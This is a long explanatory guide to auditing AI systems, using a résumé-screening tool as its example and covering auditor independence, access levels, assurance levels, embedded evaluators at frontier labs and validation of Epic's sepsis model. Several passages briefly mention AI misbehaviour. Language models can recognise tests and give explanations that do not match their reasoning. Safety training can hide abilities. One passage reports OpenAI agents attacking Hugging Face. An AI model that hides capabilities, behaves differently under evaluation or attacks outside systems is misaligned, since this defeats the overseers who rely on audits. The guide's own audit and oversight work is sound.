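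Desai objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts. Schellman would probably benefit from stricter rules on who qualifies, but the objection is sound. One company could hire a firm to briefly review its documents while another gave evaluators months to test its controls, and both could keep the promise and announce that they had an external auditor.

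Illinois and the accord both leave the choice of auditor to the developer, and the official summaries of the two California laws don't mention taking it away. All of them rely on bans, disclosure or good faith, whereas the Gujarat researchers changed who chose the auditors and who paid them.

### Whether standards should come before registration

Businesses opposed AB 1405 partly because of its timing. At a hearing reported by Citizen Portal, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature", arguing that the field had no objective standards for judging an auditor's quality and that a register without them would lead to inconsistent audits and distrust. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, compared AI audits with the audited accounts that businesses depend on and called the bill "a good first step".

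The comparison with financial auditing supports both sides. Investors rely on auditors they have never met, but those auditors check accounts against detailed rules. An AI auditor may have to use criteria that the parties wrote for a single engagement. A registration number in an advertisement could also look like a mark of quality, even if the auditor had only paid a fee and filled in a form.

A state can ban auditors from negotiating for jobs with their clients before there is a technical standard for bias testing. It can also collect complaints and find out who is selling audits, which would help whoever writes the standards later. Waiting until everyone agrees on the standards may delay these measures for a very long time.

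The final timetable partly meets the critics' demands. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol from January 2027, and SB 813's work on standards is now due to begin before the register opens. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that the California laws were a first step towards future audit requirements. Registering auditors early seems reasonable as long as the agency makes clear that registration does not prove competence.

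### Questions for a prospective auditor

The employer can't wait until 2029 and may not be in California, but it can still find out a lot before it signs a contract, whoever is paying.

| Question | Warning sign in the answer |
|---|---|
| Who will do the work, and what similar systems have they tested? | The firm names only a senior partner, or describes its staff's certificates but no past work |
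| What else have you sold to the developer, and did you help design the tool or its controls? | "A different team handled that" |
| How much of your income comes from this client, or from others it could introduce? | The firm won't give even a rough share |
| Who chose the sample and the cut-off? | The developer did, after seeing some results |
| What will you need to see, and what will you do if the developer refuses? | The firm will rely on the developer's word and not mention the refusal in the report |
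| Can you show us a report in which you found a serious problem? | Every past client passed, or the firm suggests that failing is very unlikely |
| Who can change the draft? | The developer can remove findings as well as correct factual errors |
| Does any part of your fee depend on the result or on later work? | The firm offers a discount on a follow-up contract if the tool passes |
| Could another firm repeat your calculations? | The method is secret, or the firm deletes its working papers as soon as it finishes |
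| Who reviews the quality of your audits? | Nobody outside the project team |

A new firm may have no unfavourable report to show, and client confidentiality can explain why an older one won't share its reports. The employer could accept either explanation if the firm lets someone repeat its calculations. It should choose another auditor if the firm helped design the tool, earns more when the tool passes or lets the developer delete findings, because technical skill won't fix any of those problems.

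## What auditors need access to

The access an auditor needs depends on the claim they are checking. To check the screening tool's impact ratios, the auditor needs little more than the rankings and the applicants' answers on the diversity form. To find out why the tool marks down career breaks, if it does, the auditor may have to look inside the model or study the hiring decisions that the developer trained it on.

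### Grades of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box access (queries only), grey-box access (queries and some internal information) and white-box access (everything inside the model). It adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers how the developer built, tested and deployed the system.

| Grade | What the auditor gets | A question it can answer about the screening tool | A question it leaves open |
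|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Submits applications and sees the ranking | Do women reach the top tenth as often as men? | Why does this applicant rank low? |
| Grey-box | Also sees the exact scores or probabilities behind the ranking | Does a career break cost an applicant one point or thirty? | What in the model causes the loss? |
| White-box | Can inspect the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and retrain it | Does the model work out an applicant's sex from other details? | Did the developer know? |
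| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents, internal test results and conversations with staff | Did the past hiring decisions already disadvantage women? | How does the model rank new applications? |

An auditor can have outside-the-box access without white-box access, because a developer can hand over every document and still refuse to let the auditor run the model. ORCAA's audit of HireVue, for example, relied on interviews and documents and did not test the models directly.

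*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, because queries give concrete evidence about the system being audited. Queries are also easy to repeat, work on any kind of model and carry less risk of a leak. The developer's claim about the screening tool covers a fixed set of 60,000 applications, so an auditor who can run them all through the tool and knows each applicant's sex and ethnicity can fully check the limit for those groups.

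### Why queries can miss problems

Casper and colleagues agree that queries are useful but argue that they are too weak for a rigorous audit, partly because nobody can try every possible input. Suppose the tool puts anyone who attended a certain small college at the bottom of the ranking. If one applicant in 50,000 went there, a random test of 1,000 applications has a 2% chance of including any of them. An auditor with white-box access can search for such failures more efficiently using gradients, which measure how much the output shifts when the input changes slightly.

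Queries can also miss biased reasoning, and Casper and colleagues warn that a system with this flaw can still pass simple statistical tests for discrimination. Asking the system to explain itself doesn't solve this, because language models often give explanations that don't match how they reached their answers.

White-box access sometimes lets an auditor give evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter users according to their politics. If a second program can't predict from the chatbot's internal state whether a user is conservative or liberal, the chatbot is unlikely to be adjusting its answers to the user's politics. An auditor could use the same method to look for signs of parental leave inside the screening tool. Finding them would not prove that the tool penalises leave, and the methods for reading a model's internals are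 still imperfect.

An auditor who can only send queries to a general-purpose model also can't tell whether the model itself is safe or a separate filter is catching its harmful answers. And safety training can hide abilities that return after someone retrains the model on a small number of harmful examples. An auditor can check for them only by retraining the model.

The argument is convincing for models that could do serious damage through a rare failure. It is less convincing for the screening tool, because most of the risks in the register involve common events. A small vendor could spend its whole audit budget on examining the model's internals when the employer would learn more from better test data. Three of the paper's authors worked at Apollo Research, an evaluator that benefits from deeper access, but the technical points don't depend on their affiliation.

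### Protecting secrets and personal data

The screening tool's developer may fear that a competitor will learn how its model works, and privacy law may prevent the developer from sharing the job applications in its training data. Frontier developers also worry about theft, because anyone who stole a model's weights could run it without the company's safeguards.

Developers can address much of this concern by letting auditors run white-box tests on the developer's servers without copying the weights. Under one proposal, auditors write their tests using a mock model and mock data, and the developer then runs the tests on the real ones. Developers need to design the interface carefully, because some combinations of internal values would let an auditor reconstruct the model.

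For more sensitive material, auditors can work in a secure room at the developer's offices. Casper and colleagues compare this with nuclear inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs over 300 inspectors. Contracts can also require confidentiality and set penalties for breaches. Brundage and colleagues also suggest the "clean teams" used in company mergers, whose members see confidential information but take no part in decisions where that information would create a conflict of interest.

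Casper and colleagues think such measures could reduce the risk of leaks to roughly that posed by the developer's own employees, whom competitors regularly try to recruit. This seems fair for trade secrets, but model weights are harder to protect because every extra route to them must be secured.

Auditors should also be able to keep their tests secret from the developer. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that stop the developer from watching or influencing the tests. OpenMined, which builds privacy software, has tried protected computing of this kind with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, though by January 2026 only on small systems that were not in production.

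### Which evidence is strongest

The table ranks the evidence an auditor might gather on whether the screening tool marks down career breaks, with the weakest first.

| Evidence | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Statement by staff | An engineer says the team tested for it | The engineer may be mistaken or want the sale |
| Document written for the audit | A two-page summary of the test | The writer knew who would read it |
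| Record made at the time | A dated log of the test and the release approval | The developer chooses which records to hand over |
| Developer's test, rerun by the auditor | The auditor repeats the calculation with the same data and code | Any flaw in the test's design remains |
| Auditor's own test | The auditor adds parental leave to applications the developer has never seen | It covers only what the auditor thought of |

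The order holds only if all five address the same question. Testing the model cannot show whether the head of product overrode an objection before the release, but an email from that week might.

Interviews with employees help auditors decide what to test, but they are weak evidence. Employees "tell you what you're missing", said Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an engineer mentions that the tool struggles with two-column CVs, the auditor can test a few hundred of them. If the report relies only on the engineer's remark, it should say so.

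### Confirming that the audited version is in use

Naming a version and its settings in the scope doesn't guarantee that the employer will use them. The settings and software around a model can change while the model stays the same, which Brundage and colleagues call "configuration drift". In a general-purpose system, this drift can come from a new filter, a new data source or a change in which model handles a request. In the screening tool, a change to the software that extracts text from CVs could alter the rankings.

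The auditor can start by recording a hash of the model file and its settings. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Matching hashes show that two files are the same, but the employer's live system might be loading a different file.

A better check also covers the live system. The auditor keeps 500 test applications with the audited version's scores, and the employer later submits the same applications to the live tool. If the tool always gives the same application the same score, all 500 scores should match if it has not changed. The check would have less than a 1% chance of missing a change that affects 1% of applications at random, but it would miss a change that affects one in 10,000 about 95% of the time, so the employer needs the hash too.

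When a system gives different answers to the same input, the auditor has to compare the pattern of answers over many runs. Brundage and colleagues propose "statistical model signatures" based on this idea. Either way, a match applies only to the day of the check. The employer should repeat the check after every update and perhaps monthly, since it costs almost nothing.

### When the auditee knows the test

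A developer that knows the test cases can make the tool pass them without fixing the underlying fault. For the career-break test, it could add a rule telling the tool to ignore the words "parental leave". The tool would then pass, but an applicant who wrote "two years at home with my children" would still drop down the ranking.

A developer can also get a misleading pass without changing the tool. Suppose only 97.5% of applications would stay in the top tenth after the auditor's change, below the employer's minimum of 98%. A sample of 1,000 would still pass by chance about 18% of the time. A developer that draws ten samples and reports the best one has more than an 85% chance of showing a pass.

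The developer has to know the criteria to design a tool that meets them, but it doesn't need the test applications or the exact wording of the changes. The auditor should write these privately, run the test once, and use new cases if the developer asks for a retest after a repair. The developer may be able to log what the auditor submits, so cases sent to its servers are no longer secret. Some language models can also recognise a test without help from the developer.

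### When the vendor refuses access

A refusal matters less if the employer can answer its main question without the vendor's help. Before signing, it can ask for these terms:

- test access to the exact version it will use, including the scores behind the rankings
- permission to show the results to an auditor or a regulator
- notice before the developer changes the model or its default settings
- an auditor's access to internal test results, under a confidentiality agreement
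- a right to leave without penalty if the developer blocks an agreed test.

A large vendor may reject the fourth term from a small customer, but it has little excuse for rejecting the first, since the employer is only asking to try what it is paying for.

With test access, the employer can run its own old job applications through the tool, after checking that data protection law allows it. The employer can then answer the questions about group differences, but will learn little about what the developer trained the model on or whether the next version will behave the same way.

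If the employer still wants an audit, the auditor can issue a report that states the limitation, such as "The developer refused access to its training data, so we could not check whether past discrimination influenced the model." This statement belongs beside the conclusion, where a busy director will see it. Under accountants' rules, an auditor who can't get important evidence qualifies the opinion, or gives none if the gap is large enough. Brundage and colleagues go further, saying auditors should draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification.

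The employer should reject the tool if the vendor refuses both test access and an independent audit. It would have only the vendor's assurance that the tool works, and it would have to explain the rankings if someone challenged them in court.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

On Brundage and colleagues' scale for frontier developers, the confidence an auditor can express depends on the access the auditor had. The costs are rough estimates, and the last column gives the researchers' view as of January 2026.

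| Level | Time and cost | Main access | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions, with safety filters on or off; some internal information | Yes |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access, internal safety documents, incident records, interviews across the company | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
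| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, training data, continuous access to internal safety communications | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Full access for several independently chosen teams, plus checks of the computing hardware | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of what the company says without checking it. A typical conclusion would be that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. The auditor could miss an ability that takes skill to bring out, or a model the company didn't mention. The paper places the best current practice at this level and concedes that some other fields wouldn't call it an audit.

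At AAL-2, the auditor bases the conclusion mainly on evidence they gather directly, for instance by repeating a sample of the company's tests. The auditor also confirms that the audited system is the deployed one. This should expose sloppy work and selective reporting, but the auditor assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone.

At AAL-3, the auditor may examine any system or decision, and someone other than the company must fund the audit. The auditor should catch most attempts at concealment, but an extremely sophisticated deception could still succeed, for example if the company tampered with the monitoring equipment.

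AAL-4 is meant to work even when a company or government is trying hard to cheat. It includes short-notice inspections and rewards for whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses such as verifying an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

"Frontier AI Auditing" recommends AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The scale is helpful because it shows what each kind of audit would miss. But it combines length, depth and breadth in one number, and an auditor might have deep access to a single training run and none to the rest of the company. Readers would still need a description of what the auditor saw, which Illinois's SB 315 will require companies to publish.

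### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Until this autumn, evaluators mostly tested frontier models from outside. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it could query a version without guardrails and read the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the account METR published.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version before release is too late. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the problem arose much earlier in development. In September, both companies' chief executives promised to let evaluators work inside their companies.

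Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that METR staff had begun to receive "employee-like access". Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026).

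OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations, listed in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a narrower task than METR has at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | Scope | Access | Publication and redaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Models, incidents, safety practices and risk management | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors; the company encourages staff to share information | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture |
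| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their own controls | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records; pre-approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI can request redaction of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Versions saved during that run, transcripts and monitoring records | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
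| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site; a handful of models, selected tests and safety documents | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI; redaction of non-public information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Model internals | Publishes findings as work progresses, but mainly serves OpenAI's researchers |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but says it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also says its access is not "employee-like". Von Arx told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak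 to other employees and that no standards exist yet for this kind of work. Anthropic had made the same point about standards in September.

Apollo Research can't publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI employees unless it establishes the finding independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but also gives the company some control over evidence that might embarrass it. Apollo Research may say publicly when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

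Anthropic's terms look better on paper, but redaction still removed important evidence from the first major report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which is broader than the categories it announced in October. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say that they rested partly on redacted evidence, so readers know that evidence is missing but can't check the reasoning.

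Delaying publication can also weaken a report. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish their findings. That is sensible for a security hole that an attacker could use. For other problems, a long delay could mean that customers adopt a model before they learn what was wrong with it.

Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, but OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and decides on each request for more access. Transluce plans to publish which requests OpenAI approved or declined. It will also give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, including anything OpenAI removes from the public version.

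## Testing predictive performance

Meeting the employer's two limits on group differences doesn't show that the screening tool finds good candidates. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an audit of AI résumé screeners, warns that a tool can look unbiased because it can't tell relevant from irrelevant experience. The auditor therefore has to test how well the tool predicts. The methods for doing this also suit other systems that score, classify or forecast, and much of the best evidence on them comes from hospitals.

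### From counts to metrics

Suppose 10,000 people apply, 2,000 of them are suitable, and the tool recommends everyone who scores above a cut-off. It recommends 80% of the suitable applicants and leaves out 85% of the unsuitable ones. A confusion matrix compares the tool's recommendations with the truth:

| | Suitable | Unsuitable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended | 1,600 true positives (TP) | 1,200 false positives (FP) | 2,800 |
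| Not recommended | 400 false negatives (FN) | 6,800 true negatives (TN) | 7,200 |

The usual metrics follow from these counts or from the scores behind them.

| Metric | Formula | In plain words | Result here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | The tool recommends this share of the suitable applicants. | 80% |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | The tool leaves out this share of the unsuitable applicants. | 85% |
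| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | This share of the recommended applicants are suitable. | 57% |
| Area under the curve (AUC) | P(S > U) + ½ P(S = U), where S and U are the scores of a random suitable and a random unsuitable applicant | This is the chance that the tool scores the suitable one higher, counting a tie as half. | Needs the scores |
| Calibration | Share suitable among applicants given probability p = p, for every p | Of the applicants given a 70% chance of being suitable, about 70% are. | Needs predicted probabilities |

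An AUC of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means it is perfect. The AUC covers the whole ranking, but the employer's recruiters read only the top tenth, or 1,000 applications, so even a perfect ranking would show them only half of the 2,000 suitable people. The employer should therefore also ask for the precision within the top tenth.

A tool can have an excellent AUC and poor calibration, because AUC depends only on how the tool ranks people, and halving every predicted probability leaves the ranking unchanged. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) recommends concentrating on how well the scores separate the two groups, calibration, and whether using the model leads to better decisions. For the screening tool, calibration matters less if recruiters use only the order of the scores, but it matters a lot if a manager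 reads a score of 70 as a 70% chance of success.

### Why the buyer has to repeat the test

If only 500 of the 10,000 applicants are suitable, a tool with the same sensitivity and specificity makes 400 correct recommendations and 1,425 wrong ones. Its precision drops from 57% to 22% because there are fewer suitable applicants to recommend and its 15% error rate now applies to 9,500 unsuitable applicants instead of 8,000. Its accuracy, the share of all applicants it classifies correctly, rises slightly from 84% to 85%. Rejecting everyone would be 95% accurate, so an employer learns very little from a vendor that advertises only accuracy.

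The employer could do this arithmetic itself if it knew that the vendor's sensitivity and specificity would hold for its own applicants, but they may not. The vendor's test pool might include many people with no relevant qualifications, who are easy to screen out, while the employer's application form already turns those people away. The vendor's figures are a reason to try the tool, but the employer has to retest it on its own applicants. Researchers call this external validation, which means testing a model on data from a different setting than the one it was developed in.

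### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells health-record software to more than half of US hospitals, offered a model that regularly scored each patient's risk of sepsis. Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

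In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and other researchers published an external validation of Epic's sepsis prediction model, using past records from their own hospital. The records covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 7% of the stays. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers measured 0.63, according to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. At the alert threshold they examined, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays and missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Its precision was 12%, so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one with sepsis.

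Singh attributed the gap to how Epic had labelled its data. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset from the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. Using 405,000 encounters couldn't fix this because they all had the same kind of label. Singh added that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides had defined sepsis differently.

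University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 patients, in which the model performed worse when researchers counted only its earlier predictions. The model ranked patients with sepsis above the others 87% of the time when predictions from the whole hospital stay were counted. This fell to 62% for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% for those made before anyone ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspect that the model was picking up clinicians' own suspicions from the tests and treatments they ordered.

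Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in external validations of the first version of Epic's sepsis model, so at least one matched the top of Epic's range. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where sepsis was more common and more patients had several illnesses.

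Epic released a new version of its sepsis algorithm in 2022 and adopted an international consensus definition of sepsis. The company said it had started work in February 2021, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review. That was four months before the critical study appeared, so the study may have influenced the work but can't have prompted it.

The new version of Epic's sepsis model is better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 depending on the site, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. Epic's own figures for the new version were 0.83 to 0.86. But with its threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the new version's precision was only 13% to 26%.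 The score needed to catch that share ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or send its staff too many alerts.

These results may slightly overstate how well the model performs. Clinicians could see its alerts, and an alert might lead them to order the cultures and antibiotics that count towards the definition of sepsis. All four health systems had also tuned the model on their own past patients, so a hospital that skips this step can't expect the same performance. More than 100 organisations were still using the old version in August 2025.

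### Data the developer has not used

The auditor of the screening tool needs applications that the developer did not use to train or adjust it. Otherwise the tool may do well partly because it was trained on the answers, a problem known as data leakage. Leakage can happen when the same applicant appears in both the training and test data, or when a file contains information that nobody had at the time of the decision, such as the date of a second interview in an old application.

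The auditor can prevent much of this leakage by using applications that arrived after the developer finished training, leaving out people who also appear in the training data, and deleting everything the employer's staff added to the files later. Researchers often fail to prevent leakage. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) cites a review by Kapoor and Narayanan that found it in at least 294 papers across 17 disciplines.

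### An outcome worth predicting

Deciding who counts as suitable is harder. The easiest label to get is whether the employer invited the person to an interview, but a tool that predicts this well has only learned to agree with past recruiters, including when they were wrong. Zhao and Wei (2026) point out in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* that such records also mix up who was qualified, who wanted the job and whose application anyone saw.

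Later outcomes, such as passing probation, are closer to what the employer cares about, but they exist only for the people it chose. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) calls this the "selective labels" problem. If the tool favours someone the employer never interviewed, nobody knows how an interview would have gone.

*Decision Traces* (Shafiq, 2026) shows the value of a better label, in this case later sales records. The study compared these records with the keywords in the job applicant profiles of 10,765 agents hired by a large US insurer. Of the 3,597 keywords with enough data to test, none predicted success after a strict correction for the number of tests. Agents with insurance experience reached a sales milestone less often than those without it (28% against 34%).

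The study comes from a company whose scoring system the insurer uses, and it covers only people who were hired. Managers may have hired inexperienced applicants only if they were impressive in other ways, which would make experience look less useful than it is among all applicants. Still, an employer that has always filtered on experience has good reason to run the same check.

One way to get labels for rejected applicants is to have two hiring managers independently rate a random sample of applications without seeing the tool's scores. The sample must include applications that the tool ranked low. These labels are still human opinions, but they don't depend on who got an interview.

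Evaluators can also construct cases with a known answer. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) generated pairs of CVs in which one candidate had everything the other had plus one to three more relevant qualifications, and asked nine language models to pick the better candidate or decline to choose. With one extra qualification, OpenAI's GPT-5 was right in 83% or 90% of pairs, depending on which model had written the CVs. With three, it was right at least 98% of the time. Across all nine models, results were on average 9 percentage points lower with real CVs.

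Newer models may do better, but the method is still useful because an employer can repeat it with its own job descriptions. The method assumes that the qualifications listed there matter, and Shafiq's results suggest that an employer should check this too.

### Comparison and confidence intervals

The screening tool should be better than the employer's current method, even if it isn't perfect. To compare the two, the employer must test both on the same applications. Suppose the recruiters, working without the tool, recommend 70% of the 2,000 suitable applicants and 10% of the 8,000 unsuitable ones. That gives 1,400 correct recommendations and 800 wrong ones, a precision of 64%. The tool recommends 200 more suitable applicants but also 400 more unsuitable ones. An employer that struggles to fill its vacancies might accept this, while one with plenty of good applicants probably wouldn't.

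The auditor should report a confidence interval with each figure, because another sample of applicants would give a slightly different result. A method that produces 95% intervals captures the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. For a proportion p measured on n people, a common approximation is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For sensitivity, n is the number of suitable applicants in the test. If the tool recommends 80 out of 100 suitable applicants, the interval runs from 72% to 88%. Halving its width would take about four times as many suitable applicants. The Wilson interval, a refinement of this formula, is more reliable for small samples. If the tool recommends 20 out of 25, the Wilson interval runs from 61% to 91%, which is too wide to tell a good tool from a mediocre one.

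The AUC has no such simple formula. Wong and colleagues used the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws random samples from the test data, recalculates the metric and records how much it varies. If some people applied several times, the auditor should draw all of a person's applications together instead of drawing single applications, because one person's applications resemble each other.

A confidence interval accounts only for sampling error. Even a very narrow interval around Epic's original AUC would not have made the billing codes more reliable.

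### Averages and imperfect inputs

A model can perform well overall but badly for a particular group. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 198,494 encounters at nine hospitals and measured an overall AUC of 0.89. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, the group with most of the sepsis cases, the AUC was 0.75. The overall figure was higher partly because two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits by people who went home, very few of whom had sepsis.

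Job applications can have the same problem. The screening tool may easily separate accountants from people who have never worked in an office, yet be poor at choosing between two accountants. The auditor should report results separately for each type of job, for applicants who meet the basic requirements, and for each demographic group. Comparisons between demographic groups also need fairness metrics. Small groups produce wide intervals. Dutta and colleagues had only 36 sepsis cases among patients recorded as multiracial or of another race, and the interval for the AUC in that group ran from 0.85 to 0.94.

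The auditor should also test how the system handles input that is worse than the developer expected. For example, the auditor could scan some CVs at an angle, remove dates, change the layout or leave out a section, then check how far each applicant moves in the ranking. Epic advises against relying on its new model in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without an available blood count, who made up 30% of the sepsis cases at the University of Michigan. Counting those cases as missed would lower the model's sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%.

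The output format can also affect test results. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four language models on 210 résumés. Numerical scores generally reflected changes in qualifications better than pass-or-fail judgments did, and when a model compared two résumés, its choice depended on which came first. The audit's scope should therefore specify the output format along with the other settings, and the auditor should repeat the runs if the tool relies on a generative model.

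### A silent trial

In a silent trial, the system processes real cases as they arrive, but nobody sees its output. Dutta and colleagues ran one for a sepsis model from March to August 2024. The model scored every adult patient every 15 minutes, and the hospitals stored the scores without showing them to clinicians, so alerts could not change the outcomes used to judge the model. The AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across three common definitions of sepsis, and a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk.

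The employer could run the screening tool silently for two months while recruiters work as usual. It should fix the tool's version and pass mark beforehand. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a medical review, suggests checking for missing data, delays, poor calibration, weak results in subgroups and cases unlike those the model can handle, all of which apply to hiring too. The employer could also interview a few dozen people whom the tool ranked highly but the recruiters rejected, along with a few chosen at random from the rest. These interviews would supply some of the outcomes that old records lack.

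An employer that receives 40 applications a month would wait a long time for a useful result from a silent trial. It may have to rely on old applications or share a trial with similar employers. According to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, even medicine has no formal guidance on running silent trials, and practice varies widely. An international project is now writing guidance, and its leader wants these trials to become mandatory for medical AI, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*. Until that guidance appears, a buyer who hears that a product has passed a silent trial should ask how long the trial lasted and what would have counted as failing.

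### What staff do with the output

A silent trial can't show how recruiters will respond to the ranking. If the tool recommends 80% of suitable applicants but recruiters open only 60% of the recommended applications, chosen roughly at random, they will see 48% of the suitable people. Recruiters may also trust the tool too much. Roy and colleagues cite an experiment in which biased recommendations from a language model changed the decisions of the people reviewing them.

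At the thresholds Wong and colleagues used, hospital staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one that correctly predicted sepsis within 12 hours. Nurses who have dismissed 20 false alarms may well dismiss the next alert too.

A model that performs worse than expected can still help if staff know how to respond to its alerts. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) found that a vendor's model for children performed worse in two emergency departments than the vendor had reported. Each alert prompted staff to meet and discuss the child. After the departments introduced the model, children with sepsis received fluids about 17 minutes sooner on average, but the fall in deaths was not statistically significant. The researchers compared periods before and after the launch, so other changes over those years may explain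 some of the improvement.

The employer can get stronger evidence by choosing vacancies at random and showing recruiters the ranking for only half of them. If the ranking doesn't help recruiters find more suitable people, or find them faster, the employer has little reason to buy the tool, even if its AUC is high.

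## Testing for bias

A screening tool can predict well overall and still pass over suitable women more often than suitable men. The employer's two limits on group differences cover part of this risk. For jobs in New York City, the employer must also comply with Local Law 144, which has been enforced since July 2023. The law bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year.

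### New York City's calculation

*The Rules of the City of New York* set out the minimum an auditor must calculate. For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and divides it by the highest rate of any group to get the impact ratio. The auditor does this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of these, such as Asian women.

Suppose the screening tool recommends 300 of 1,000 men and 184 of 800 women:

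| Group | Applicants | Recommended | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,000 | 300 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Women | 800 | 184 | 23% | 0.77 |

The women's ratio is below 0.8, so the tool fails the four-fifths rule. Selecting eight more women would have raised the ratio to 0.8, but it would have taken 56 more to match the men's rate.

The city's rules don't set a pass mark or mention the four-fifths rule, although Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) write in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* that the law relies on it. The rule comes from federal guidelines of 1978. The EEOC, the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, voted 2-1 on 8 December 2026 to rescind it, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. Employers can still be liable for disparate impact, even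 from a practice that looks neutral. The screening tool's 80% limit also stands, because the employer wrote it into the audit's criteria.

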